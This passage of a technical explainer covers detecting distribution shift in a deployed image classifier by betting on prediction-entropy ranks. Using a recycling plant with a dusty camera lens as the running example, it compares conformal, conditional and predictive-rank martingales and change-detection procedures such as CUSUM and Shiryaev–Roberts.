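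If each bettor started with a full dollar and we raised an alarm as soon as either reached $20, the test would not be valid. Each bettor has a false-alarm probability of up to 5%, so the probability for the pair could be as high as 10%.

Kuang and Xia tested these bettors on three symmetric shifts away from a standard normal distribution. One raised the standard deviation to 1.5, and the other two kept it at 1 but made extreme values more common. After 1,000 observations, the order bettor had detected almost none of the shifts, while the dispersion bettor and the average had detected nearly all. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the order bettor does well by itself, it needed 20 images to reach an 80% detection rate and the average needed 26.

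Some shifts escape both bettors. If all values of u cluster near 1/4 and 3/4 in equal numbers, the mean is 1/2 and |2u − 1| is always close to 1/2. Betting on a third feature could detect this shift, but any finite list of features leaves other shifts undetected.

### Shifts that leave entropy unchanged

More elaborate bets on u cannot help if u is still uniformly distributed. For example, dust might make clear plastic look like frosted glass. If the classifier calls it glass with the same distribution of entropies as when it correctly called it plastic, the arm missorts every piece and the bettor earns nothing. The bettor can profit from confident mistakes if they make entropy unusually low. For instance, if washed-out photographs all got a probability of 0.999 for clear plastic, u would move towards zero and a bettor with a negative λ would profit.

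The Kullback–Leibler divergence between new and old data limits how fast log wealth can grow. Replacing each photograph with the entropy of the model's prediction can lower this divergence but never raise it, and for some large shifts the divergence falls to zero.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how confident a model can be when it is wrong. The study tested language models that choose from a list of options and give each a probability. A small model was right 73.3% of the time on familiar tasks but 18.4% of the time when sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. On that task, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 47 percentage points. On the same task and on a set of financial news, 30% to 60% of its 5% most confident decisions were wrong.

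*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes how a network can map an input unlike anything in its training data to a region of its internal representation where its output is confident. Temperature scaling, a common correction that uses a single setting to make all probabilities more or less extreme, does not solve this.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe the loss of information geometrically. The last layer of one image network in their study reads 768 features. The maximum class probability is a single number, so near any given image it changes noticeably along only one direction in this 768-dimensional space and stays almost the same along the other 767. The same argument applies to entropy and any other smooth score that consists of one number, so it is a reason to monitor more than one score, but not to replace entropy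 with another single score.

Finally, a concept shift such as the customer's new rule on black trays leaves every value of u unchanged, so the test cannot detect it. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states this limit for unlabelled streams in general.

### Other scores

The maximum class probability is the measure most similar to entropy. With two classes, both rank all photographs in the same order of uncertainty, so they lead to equivalent bets. With three or more, they can disagree. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) are more uncertain than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) by maximum probability but less uncertain by entropy (0.69 compared with 0.95). In Gogulapati's experiment, the two measures ranked errors almost equally well.

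Saeed and colleagues found a much larger difference when they used the scores to detect shifts. Each of their streams contained 200 familiar decisions followed by 200 from a shifted source. They monitored most scores with CUSUM, a classical method that keeps a running sum of deviations, and set the alarm levels by simulation so that at most 5% of unchanged streams would trigger an alarm. For the predicted labels, they compared the counts in windows of 50 decisions with the usual frequencies. The table shows the share of shifted streams that each monitor detected, first for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and then for one with 4 billion.

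| Monitored quantity | New subject area | Inputs outside the known classes | Changed class frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 33%, 6% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Maximum probability | 98%, 97% | 98%, 94% | 0%, 0% |
| Distance to reference examples | 97%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% |
| Counts of predicted labels | 97%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% |

Entropy did badly here, but the result may not apply to an image classifier with fixed classes. The number of options varied between the tasks, and Saeed and colleagues describe their entropy score as normalised, which usually means divided by the logarithm of the number of options. A choice between two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a normalised entropy of 0.47. With 77 options, four of which have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.29, although the model is less sure. This could explain why entropy missed shifts that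 the maximum probability detected. At the plant, the number of classes is always the same, so normalising divides every entropy by the same constant, which leaves u unchanged.

The energy score is −log Σ exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit of class k, the raw score that a network converts into a probability. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all probabilities and the entropy unchanged but lowers the energy by 5, so energy retains information that entropy discards. *Softmax is not Enough* recommends energy because it tends to be high for unfamiliar inputs. The evidence is less favourable for finding errors. Schirmer and colleagues found that energy gave looser estimates of a model's error than the maximum probability did. In Saeed and colleagues' experiments, energy ranked errors backwards because the models' option scores were already log probabilities, so the sum in the formula no longer measured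 confidence.

Another option is the distance from a photograph's features to a class prototype, a typical point for that class. In Gogulapati's experiment, a misclassified photograph had higher entropy than a correctly classified one 92% of the time, but it was farther from the prototype of its predicted class only 82% of the time. But distance does better in some settings. Some methods of test-time adaptation change only the last layer and rescale its class prototypes at every step, which at first makes the model's uncertainty nearly the same for all inputs. Schirmer and colleagues found that the distance to the nearest prototype then tracked error better than the maximum probability did.

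A score that detects shifts well can still be poor at finding errors. In Saeed and colleagues' study, the distance to reference examples detected nearly every new subject area, within about 12 decisions. But a model that used only these distances to predict which decisions were wrong did little better than chance. Shin and Kim also found that distances ranked errors less well than the maximum probability, but using both matched or improved on the maximum probability alone in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift.

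No score seems to be best everywhere. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a benchmark with this result on medical images under distribution shift. The engineers could therefore run separate bettors on entropy, feature distance and predicted labels, and average the bettors' wealth. The log of the average is at most log 3 ≈ 1.10 below the log-wealth of the best bettor.

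According to Zhou and colleagues, a narrow score detects the expected shift quickly but may miss others that a broader score would detect more slowly. They let the bettor learn from past inputs what to measure next. In one version, a language model proposes concepts in plain words that might distinguish recent inputs from older ones. On three real streams of text or images, these adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed score at the same false-alarm level. With a finite reference sample, their guarantee on the average run length holds only approximately.

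### When the class frequencies change

A change in class frequencies can trigger a monitor based on entropy even if the classifier works as well as ever. Let F(h | y) be the fraction of photographs of class y with an entropy of at most h. The fraction for the whole test stream is then

Σ q(y) F(h | y),

where q(y) is the frequency of class y. In a label shift only the frequencies change. If all classes have the same distribution of entropies, the sum stays the same and the monitor detects nothing. If some classes are easier than others, it usually changes.

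Suppose the belt normally carries equal amounts of cardboard and clear plastic. Cardboard is easy to recognise and fills the lower half of the range of u, while plastic fills the upper half. After the holidays, cardboard makes up 75% of the stream. The mean of u falls to 0.375, and a bettor with the best fixed λ reaches a wealth of 20 after about 31 photographs. If the classifier mislabels 2% of cardboard and 6% of plastic, its error has fallen from 4% to 3%. The distribution has changed, so the alarm is correct, but it is no reason to alter the model.

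Bar and colleagues name this as a weakness of their method, since such an alarm could start an unnecessary adaptation. In Saeed and colleagues' experiments, however, changes in class frequencies did not show up in the entropy. They explain that each input still looked familiar and the model remained equally confident. Engineers can check which case applies to their own classifier by comparing the entropies of labelled source photographs between classes.

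Differences between classes can come from the training data. According to *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation*, entropy gives biased estimates of uncertainty for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, because some classes were far more common than others in its training data. The paper proposes a more general entropy formula with a separate setting for each class. A constant bias of this kind does not harm a monitor while class frequencies are stable, because the source entropies contain the same bias.

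Bar and colleagues suggest two remedies for label shift but have not tested either. One is to keep a small store of recent inputs, balanced across predicted classes, and to monitor samples from it instead of the raw stream. At the plant, the store would hold as many photographs of plastic as of cardboard, even when most items on the belt are cardboard. But the balance depends on the classifier's own predictions, which a dusty lens can distort. Also, if the same photograph were drawn twice, the bettor could partly predict the second value of u, so the martingale argument would need changes.

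The other remedy is to reweight the source distribution by giving each source photograph of class y a weight of q(y)/p(y), the ratio of the new class frequency to the old. In the example, cardboard gets a weight of 1.5 and plastic 0.5. An entropy on the border between the two classes then has u = 0.75 instead of 0.5, and u is uniform again under the new frequencies.

Without labels, q(y) is unknown, but one way to estimate it is from the predicted classes. Suppose the classifier labels 95% of cardboard and 5% of plastic as cardboard. If it predicts cardboard for 72.5% of the stream, the true share of cardboard, q, satisfies 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.725, which gives q = 0.75.

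This calculation fails when the photographs change too. Suppose the true share is still 50%, but dust makes the classifier label 20% of plastic as cardboard. The classifier now predicts cardboard for 57.5% of the stream, and the same equation gives a share of about 58%. The reweighting would then treat part of the dust's effect as a change in the waste, which could hide the shift the monitor should detect.

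Small errors in the weights also matter. If the true share of cardboard is 75% and the engineers use 70%, the mean of u is 0.475 instead of 0.5. A bettor with a suitable λ would reach a wealth of 20 after roughly 800 photographs, or about 80 seconds at ten photographs a second.

A simpler precaution is to look at the predicted labels after an alarm. A jump in cardboard predictions suggests that the waste has changed, though dust can cause the same jump. Even with labels, the two causes are hard to tell apart. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tests a method for sorting alarms by cause on a stream with two classes and a label for every input. At one setting, the method correctly attributed 93% of the alarms caused by changed class frequencies and 86% of those caused by a changed relation between inputs and labels.

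## Comparing new inputs with a limited reference sample

The engineers at the recycling plant have to estimate the source distribution function F from a reference sample of n held-out source photographs. They replace u = F(H) with û, the fraction of the n reference entropies at or below the new photograph's entropy.

When n is large, û is close to u. But every photograph is compared with the same reference sample, so the errors in û don't average out over the stream. A bettor can learn these errors and make money from them even while the lens is still clean.

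### How a bettor profits when nothing has changed

Suppose the reference sample contains one photograph (n = 1). Each new photograph then has an even chance of having higher entropy than the reference. The probability that ten in a row do is 1/11, because this happens whenever the reference has the lowest entropy of the eleven. If the comparisons were independent, the probability would be 1/1,024. After a few higher entropies, a bettor should therefore expect more of them, even on clean data.

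A larger sample reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the reference photographs happen to be slightly easier than usual, new entropies rank too high. For a given sample, the mean of û on clean photographs typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.29/√n, which is 0.029 for n = 100 and 0.009 for n = 1,000. With an error of this size, the best fixed bet gains about 1/(2n) in log wealth per photograph, so wealth reaches 20 after about 6n photographs. At ten photographs a second, that takes one minute for n = 100 and ten minutes for n = 1,000. A learner such as the online Newton step takes longer because it has to find this bet, but its wealth also eventually passes any threshold.

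In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) simulated this naive test on unchanged data, with 100 runs for each sample size. The false-alarm rate was highest with small reference samples, but it exceeded the intended 5% even with large ones.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the randomness of a fixed reference sample persists however many new inputs arrive. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives the exact distribution of the resulting error for a simple rule that flags unusual inputs. If the engineers want to flag the most uncertain 10% of clean photographs and set the cut-off from 100 reference photographs, there is a 5.5% chance that they will flag more than 15%. With 1,600 reference photographs, they are very unlikely to flag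 more than 12%. But if they want to flag only 1%, then even with 1,600 there is a chance of a few percent that they will flag more than 1.5%.

The naive version is easy to build by accident. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) present a software package whose streaming example compares every input with one fixed sample. They warn that Ville's inequality applies only if each bet is fair given the past, and that their fixed-sample curves are only illustrations. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a fixed sample of 500 scores and also acknowledges that it has no proof for repeated use of that sample. It relies instead on measured false-alarm rates, which were at most 1% for each of four classifiers. Such measurements are useful, but they cover only the stream lengths tested. They also need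 many runs, because 50 clean streams with no alarms are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%.

### Ranking each input among all earlier ones

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced conformal test martingales in 2003. These tests rank each new entropy among the reference entropies and all the entropies that have arrived since. When photograph t arrives, there are n + t values, including the new one. The randomised conformal p-value is

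p = (number of lower values + U × number of equal values) / (n + t),

where the equal values include the new one itself and U is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If n = 4 and the first new entropy exceeds three of the four reference entropies, then p = (3 + U)/5, a random value between 0.6 and 0.8. A high p here means high entropy, and the bettor treats values near either end as evidence, whereas a textbook test counts only small p-values.

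A sequence is exchangeable if every order of its values is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, so clean photographs and reference photographs together form an exchangeable sequence. The newest value is then equally likely to have any of the n + t ranks. Each rank corresponds to an interval of width 1/(n + t), and U determines a random point within it, so p is exactly uniform on [0, 1].

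The p-values are also independent of one another, because the newest value's rank among the earlier ones does not depend on the order in which they arrived. The bet 1 + λ(p − 1/2) is therefore fair at every step, and the false-alarm guarantee is exact for any n, even n = 0.

However, the bettor is allowed to see only the p-values, not the entropies. If all the entropies so far happened to be above 0.9 and the bettor knew that this classifier's entropies are usually around 0.3, the bettor would expect the next one to rank low and could profit on clean data. In *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, Saha and Ramdas (2024) recall a proof that a test of exchangeability is powerless if the bettor sees every observation in full and bets on one at a time.

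Saha and Ramdas avoid this problem by revealing observations in pairs. The bettor learns the two values but not their order, and bets on which came first. This works well if each value depends on the one before, but it is a poor way to detect dust that arrives suddenly and stays, because two dusty photographs, like two clean ones, are equally likely to come in either order.

### How shifted inputs hide the shift

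Once dust settles on the lens, dusty photographs start to enter the comparison set. A new dusty photograph ranks high among the clean ones but, on average, in the middle of the other dusty ones. Suppose the shift moves the mean of u by Δ, and the comparison set contains N clean and m dusty photographs. The mean of p is then about

1/2 + Δ × N/(N + m).

In the dusty-lens example, Δ = 0.1. With N = 100, the bettor's edge falls from 0.1 to 0.05 after 100 dusty photographs and to 0.01 after 900. The expected gain in log wealth per photograph is roughly proportional to the square of the edge, so the total expected gain is finite, at about 0.062 × N. For N = 100 this is 6.2. An alarm at a wealth of 20 requires a log wealth of 3.0, which a bettor who always made the best bet would reach after about 94 dusty photographs, compared with 48 if F were known. For N = 40 the total is only 2.5, so a typical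 run never triggers the alarm.

Shaer and colleagues call this test-time contamination. They demonstrated it with 100 reference values and 300 further values from a standard normal distribution. They then added 2,000 values whose mean was one standard deviation higher. The p-values jumped after the change and then drifted back towards 0.5. By the formula above, their mean falls from 0.76 just after the change to about 0.54 at the end.

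Saha and Ramdas noted in 2024 that nobody had proved that conformal test martingales eventually detect any particular class of shifts. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) analyses detection power and delay for a version that bets with histograms, and calibrates the alarm threshold on reference data without a shift instead of always using 1/α.

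### Keeping the sample fixed and taxing each bet

Shaer and colleagues' own method, the conditional conformal test martingale, compares every new entropy with the original reference sample only. To stop the bettor from profiting from errors in that sample, they subtract a penalty from each bet. The wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(û − 1/2) − |λ|ε,

with a limit on λ that keeps the factor from becoming negative. Liu and colleagues compare the last term to a tax, because the bettor pays it whatever the outcome. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.043, a û of 0.9 gives a factor of 1.357 instead of 1.4, and a û of 0.5 gives 0.957 instead of 1.

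The tax rate ε comes from a confidence band around the estimated distribution function. An inequality that Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1956 implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

ε = √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true F at every point. For δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.136 for n = 100 and 0.043 for n = 1,000. The band extends this far both above and below the estimate.

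Suppose the reference sample is good, meaning that the band contains F. On clean photographs, u has a mean of 1/2 and û differs from u by at most ε. The bettor's expected gain from this error is at most |λ|ε, which equals the tax. The expected factor is therefore at most 1, so the wealth is a test supermartingale and Ville's inequality applies.

The tax also reduces the gain from real shifts. The mean of û must move by more than ε before any fixed bet makes money on average. The dusty lens moves it by 0.1, but with 100 reference photographs the tax is 0.136, so the bettor will usually never detect the shift. Bringing the tax below 0.1 takes at least 185 reference photographs. With 1,000, an edge of 0.057 remains, and a bettor who knew the best λ would need roughly 150 new photographs, compared with 48 without the tax.

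The deduction for reference-sample error is larger than necessary for this bet. The band limits the error at every point of the distribution, but the expected gain depends only on the error in the mean of û. For n = 1,000, that error is below 0.018 in 95% of reference samples, less than half the band's limit of 0.043.

Shaer and colleagues prove that their test eventually raises an alarm with probability one if the edge remaining after tax is positive. Their bound on the expected delay is roughly proportional to one over the square of that edge, so halving the edge roughly quadruples the bound.

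### Predicting the next rank exactly

Kuang and Xia also keep the reference sample fixed, but they deduct nothing from the bet's payoff. Instead, they work out how likely each rank is, given the earlier ranks, and make the bet fair under those probabilities.

The n reference entropies divide the range of possible entropies into n + 1 slots. If nothing has changed, the probability that photograph t falls into a given slot is

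(1 + number of earlier photographs in that slot) / (n + t).

Suppose the four reference entropies are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. They divide the range of possible values into five slots, and the first new photograph has a probability of 1/5 of landing in each. Say its entropy is 0.95, which puts it in the top slot. The five known values now create six gaps, and by exchangeability the next value is equally likely to fall into any of them. Two of the six gaps lie above 0.9, so the top slot has a probability of 2/6 = 1/3, and each of the others has 1/6. If the second photograph also lands in the top slot, that slot's probability rises to 3/7.

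A slot that has just received a photograph probably covers a large share of the source distribution, so it is more likely to receive the next one. Kuang and Xia's proof formalizes this by treating the unknown shares as random and updating them after each photograph. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) had described the same law as a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each of n + 1 colours, where each drawn ball is returned with another of the same colour. For n = 1, the probability of ten high results in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, as before.

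The bettor then multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(û − m), where m is the mean of û under the predicted probabilities and λ lies between −1 and 1. In the example with four reference entropies, m is 0.5 for the first photograph, 0.583 after one photograph in the top slot, and 0.643 after two. With λ = 1, three top-slot photographs in a row multiply the wealth by 1.5 × 1.417 × 1.357 ≈ 2.88, compared with 1.5³ ≈ 3.38 for the naive bettor. Repeated high values earn less because they could partly result from a reference sample with too few high entropies.

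The expected factor is exactly 1 at every step, so the wealth is a test martingale for any n and any source distribution. Kuang and Xia call it a predictive rank martingale. The construction also works with the dispersion score and with the average of several bettors.

Even with a fixed sample, the bettor loses some of the edge, because the prediction m also rises as dusty photographs fill the upper slots. Kuang and Xia show that for a shift at the start, the expected value of û − m is about Δ(n + 1)/(n + t), so it has halved by the time the stream is as long as the reference sample. The shrinkage is almost the same as with a contaminated comparison set. Conditional conformal martingales avoid it, but the tax applies to every bet they make.

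### What the experiments found

Kuang and Xia reran Shaer and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 repetitions, using 1,000 reference values from a standard normal distribution. They then compared the methods on the prediction entropies of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The table shows how many inputs each method needed to detect 80% of the shifts at α = 0.05.

| Setting | Predictive rank | Conditional conformal | Standard conformal |
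|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 1 at once | 24 | 30 | 37 |
| Mean rises by 2 at once | 11 | 13 | 19 |
| Mean rises by 0.015 per input | 68 | 77 | 76 |
| Mean rises by 0.05 per input | 33 | 37 | 40 |
| Corrupted images, n = 20 | 28 | not within 5,000 | 176 |
| Corrupted images, n = 30 | 23 | 3,757 | 61 |
| Corrupted images, n = 50 | 20 | 94 | 40 |

The results on images show how much the correction ε weakens the test when the reference sample is small. For δ = 0.05, ε is 0.30 for n = 20, 0.25 for n = 30 and 0.19 for n = 50. The mean of û can move by at most 0.5, so with 20 reference images the bettor has an edge only when the corruption is very strong.

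Contamination explains only part of the differences in the first rows. After 37 shifted inputs, only about 4% of the standard method's comparison set is shifted. The methods also had different betting limits. With bets written as 1 + λ(p − 1/2), λ could be at most 0.5 for the standard method, about 0.93 for the conditional method and 1 for the predictive rank method. The shift was so large that all three would have gained from betting more, so equal limits would probably narrow the gap.

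Shaer and colleagues also tested their method on ImageNet-C, using the entropies of a vision transformer and all 15 corruptions at the highest severity. They tried several reference sample sizes, including 100, 500 and 4,000, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. With 500 or more reference images, the conditional method detected shifts sooner than the standard one, and its advantage grew as the reference sample did. With 100, it failed in 9 runs to detect a digital corruption, such as pixelation, within 37,500 images, compared with 4 runs for the standard method.

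False alarms were rare in most of these tests. Kuang and Xia ran 10,000 streams of 20,000 unchanged normal values for each of several sample sizes between 10 and 5,000, and no method's false-alarm rate exceeded 5%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the only exception was the standard method on ImageNet-C with 4,000 reference images, which had a 10% rate when at least 500 clean images came first. These runs used only ten seeds, so a single unlucky order of the clean images may explain this.

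### A good sample, or an average over samples

The two methods that use a fixed reference sample give different guarantees. Suppose a company has 1,000 plants, each with its own reference sample, and sets α = δ = 0.05.

With the conditional method, on average at most 50 plants have a bad sample, for which there is no guarantee at all. At each of the other plants, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. In the worst case, all 50 plants with bad samples raise one, and so do 5% of the other 950, which makes 97.5 plants in total. This is the overall bound that Liu and colleagues give:

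α + (1 − α)δ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975.

With predictive rank martingales, at most 50 of the 1,000 plants raise a false alarm on average. But the average is over reference samples as well as streams, so a plant with an unlucky sample may have a much higher risk than 5%, and its engineers cannot tell whether their sample is unlucky. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that such a guarantee offers limited reassurance to anyone who must rely on one particular sample. Standard conformal martingales also give an average guarantee.

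The engineers could adjust the conditional method to an overall limit of 5% by, for example, setting δ = 0.025 and raising the alarm threshold from 20 to 39. With n = 1,000, this would raise the tax from 0.043 to 0.047. Shaer and colleagues used δ = 0.1 in their simulations, which gives an overall bound of 14.5%. Kuang and Xia note that no alarm threshold can lower the bound to 5% at that δ.

A stronger guarantee would limit the false alarm probability to 5% for every reference sample, but Kuang and Xia prove that a test with this guarantee could never detect any shift with probability above 5%. Any given sample of clean photographs could have come from a distribution that almost always produces dusty ones and only very rarely produces clean ones. The test could raise an alarm with probability at most 5% on a stream from that distribution, which is practically the same as a dusty stream.

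The conditional method's guarantee also requires a score without ties, as Liu and colleagues state. Kuang and Xia tested the method on a score that was 0 or 1 with equal probability and whose distribution did not change. The mean of û was about 0.75, and the released program for the conditional method raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs. Their own method, which breaks ties at random, raised one in 3.4% of runs. Entropies tied at zero could cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

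### Why a longer stream cannot replace reference data

A fixed reference sample limits how reliably any test can detect a shift, even if the stream never ends. Suppose the lens is dusty from the first deployed photograph. The engineers want an alarm if the reference photographs are clean. But if the reference photographs came through the same dusty lens, nothing has changed, and the monitor should raise no alarm with probability at least 95%. The stream looks the same in both cases, so only the n reference values can distinguish them.

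Kuang and Xia turn this argument into a bound. If the scores have a normal distribution and the shift raises their mean by μ standard deviations, no test that keeps its false-alarm level for every source distribution can detect the shift with a probability above

Φ(√n × μ − 1.645),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and α = 0.05. A shift of μ = 0.36 raises the mean of u to 0.60, as in the dusty-lens example, and a shift of μ = 0.10 raises it to 0.53. The table gives the bound for both, along with the tax rate ε for δ = 0.05.

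| Reference sample n | Tax rate ε | Highest detection rate, mean u = 0.60 | Highest detection rate, mean u = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 48% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.19 | 81% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.136 | 97% | 26% |
| 200 | 0.096 | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | almost 100% | 94% |

These are upper limits, and an actual test may do worse. Clean photographs that arrive before the shift help in the same way as extra reference photographs, provided the method learns from them. Standard conformal martingales and predictive rank martingales do, but the conditional method's confidence band stays as wide as it was at the start.

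### Choosing a method and a sample size

With fewer than a few hundred reference photographs, predictive rank martingales are the best choice of the three. They need no confidence band, handle ties, and did best in Kuang and Xia's tests. If the engineers have thousands and want a guarantee that holds for the particular sample they use, the conditional method makes more sense. Standard conformal martingales are useful if there is no trustworthy reference sample, since they can start without one, but they then need a long run of inputs from before the shift.

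Before choosing n, the engineers should decide how small a shift they need to detect. For the conditional method with δ = 0.05, n must be above 1.84/Δ² for the bettor to have any edge. With four times that number, the bettor keeps half the original edge. This requires about 740 reference photographs for Δ = 0.1 and 2,950 for Δ = 0.05. For predictive rank martingales, n should be several times the expected detection delay. With n = 500, the bettor still has 91% of the original edge after 50 dusty photographs.

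The reference photographs must not come from the classifier's training set. A network is usually more confident about images it has trained on, so even clean new photographs would rank too high. The sample should also cover the normal range of conditions, including different times of day and types of waste. At ten photographs a second, a camera takes 1,000 photographs in under two minutes, so the plant can easily spread them over several weeks. A clinic that takes 20 scans a day would need 50 days to collect as many.

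## Detecting a shift that starts late

Most of the dusty-lens calculations so far assumed that the dust was there from the first photograph. In practice, a monitor may run for weeks before anything changes, and it can then take much longer than a new one to detect the change. This is because its bettor has lost money on the clean photographs and, if it sets its stakes using the whole past, now bets almost nothing.

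### How a long quiet run slows the bettor

A fair bet leaves the expected wealth unchanged on clean photographs, but the typical bettor still loses because the logarithm of a fair factor is negative on average. With λ = 1.2, the best fixed bet for the dusty lens, log wealth rises by 0.062 per dusty photograph and falls by 0.068 per clean one. After 4,000 clean photographs, which take less than seven minutes on the belt, log wealth is about −272. The bettor then needs about 4,400 dusty photographs to reach a wealth of 20, compared with 48 for a bettor who starts when the dust arrives. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for the taxed bets of the conditional conformal martingale. They show that if a fixed bet loses money on clean data, the expected detection delay grows at least in proportion to the number of clean observations before the shift.

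A learner avoids most of this loss by moving λ towards zero, but it can then raise λ only slowly. The online Newton step divides each change in λ by the sum of all squared slopes so far, which is about 333 after 4,000 clean photographs, so each dusty photograph then raises λ by less than 0.001. Even if the bettor still had the full dollar, reaching a wealth of 20 would take roughly 325 dusty photographs.

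Shaer and colleagues protect the wealth by setting bets below a cut-off to zero and placing no bets during a warm-up period. A higher cut-off preserves more wealth before the shift but delays the reaction to it, so the best setting depends on when the shift will start, which is unknown in advance. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the median log wealth when the shift began was between −1 and 0 for every method, so most of the detection delay came from near-zero bets rather than lost wealth.

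### Adding fresh capital

The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy called CUSUM in 1954. Whenever the bettor has less than one dollar, CUSUM tops the balance up to one dollar before the next bet. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, adds a new dollar before every bet. If Lₜ = 1 + λₜ(uₜ − 1/2) is the factor for photograph t, and both totals start at 0, then

CUSUM: Cₜ = Lₜ × max(Cₜ₋₁, 1)

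Shiryaev–Roberts: Rₜ = Lₜ × (Rₜ₋₁ + 1).

The table shows both with λ = 1, on three low values of u followed by three high ones.

| u | Factor | Ordinary wealth | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 1.52 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.53 | 1.40 | 3.53 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.69 | 1.82 | 5.88 |
| 0.95 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 2.64 | 9.98 |

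If a new bettor starts with one dollar at each time step, CUSUM is the wealth of the richest bettor and Shiryaev–Roberts is the sum of all the bettors' wealth. After six photographs, the Shiryaev–Roberts total includes six dollars of starting capital, so 9.98 is weaker evidence than the same wealth grown from a single dollar, and Ville's inequality doesn't apply.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines an e-detector as a nonnegative process whose expected value on unchanged data, whenever the observer stops, is at most the expected number of observations so far. Shiryaev–Roberts meets this condition because it adds one dollar per observation and the bets are fair. CUSUM is never larger than Shiryaev–Roberts, so it meets the condition too. If the alarm threshold is c, the process is worth at least c when the alarm sounds, so the expected number of observations until a false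 alarm, called the average run length, is at least c.

The construction works with any e-process, so it can test null hypotheses that contain many distributions. Shin and colleagues applied it to the Cleveland Cavaliers' points margins over eight basketball seasons. Their null hypothesis was that the expected margin was at most −1, and they assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games (more than ten regular seasons), the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

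At the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts never raises an alarm later than CUSUM, and Shin and colleagues recommend it when nobody can calculate a better threshold. But if a bettor never stakes anything, the Shiryaev–Roberts total still grows by one per photograph until it reaches c, while CUSUM stays at 1. CUSUM can therefore often use a much lower threshold for the same average run length. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) points out that engineers can find CUSUM's threshold by simulation if they bet on standard conformal p-values, because these are exactly uniform on unchanged data. If both the old and the new distribution are known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any procedure with the same average run length.

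Fresh capital doesn't help much if it goes to bettors who are betting in the wrong direction. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example with two bettors whose wealth is pooled. One bets cautiously on low ranks and the other bets boldly on high ranks. On unchanged data the bold bettor loses faster, so after 1,000 observations the cautious one holds almost all the money. If the data then shift upwards, the bold bettor needs about 330 shifted observations to catch up. Applying CUSUM to their combined wealth doesn't solve this, because each new dollar is divided in the same unequal proportions. The bettors themselves have to restart with equal shares each time.

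### Dividing one dollar among all starting times

*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reports a common view that limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm is too strict, and that keeping false alarms infrequent is enough. A monitor that must meet the stricter limit can still start a new bettor before every photograph, provided that the bettors' starting amounts add up to at most one dollar. Shin and colleagues note that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α. However, the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time at which the shift begins.

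Liu and colleagues build their restarting universal portfolio in this way, using the taxed bets and fixed reference sample of the conditional conformal martingale. They treat each photograph as a trading day in a market with three assets:

- cash, which multiplies the money invested in it by 1
- an up asset, with the factor 1 + κ(û − 1/2 − ε)
- a down asset, with the factor 1 + κ(1/2 − û − ε).

Here ε is the tax rate and κ = 1/(1/2 + ε), the largest scale at which no factor can be negative. With 1,000 reference photographs, ε is 0.043 and κ is 1.84. A photograph with û = 0.9 multiplies money in the up asset by 1.66 and money in the down asset by 0.18. A photograph with û = 0.5 reduces the money in each asset by about 8%.

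Every taxed bet corresponds to dividing money between cash and one of the other assets. A bettor who would stake 30% of the maximum on high values puts 30% into the up asset and keeps 70% in cash. The bettor can therefore use Cover's universal portfolio, which needs no step size, cut-off or warm-up. After k photographs, its log wealth is at most log(2k + 1) below that of the best fixed division.

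The restarting version begins a new universal portfolio before every photograph. The one that starts at time s receives a share πₛ of the original dollar and holds it in cash until then. Let Bₜ(w) be the money that all portfolios started by time t would have if each had always used the fixed division w. Then

Bₜ₊₁(w) = Bₜ(w) × (growth factor of w on photograph t) + πₜ₊₁.

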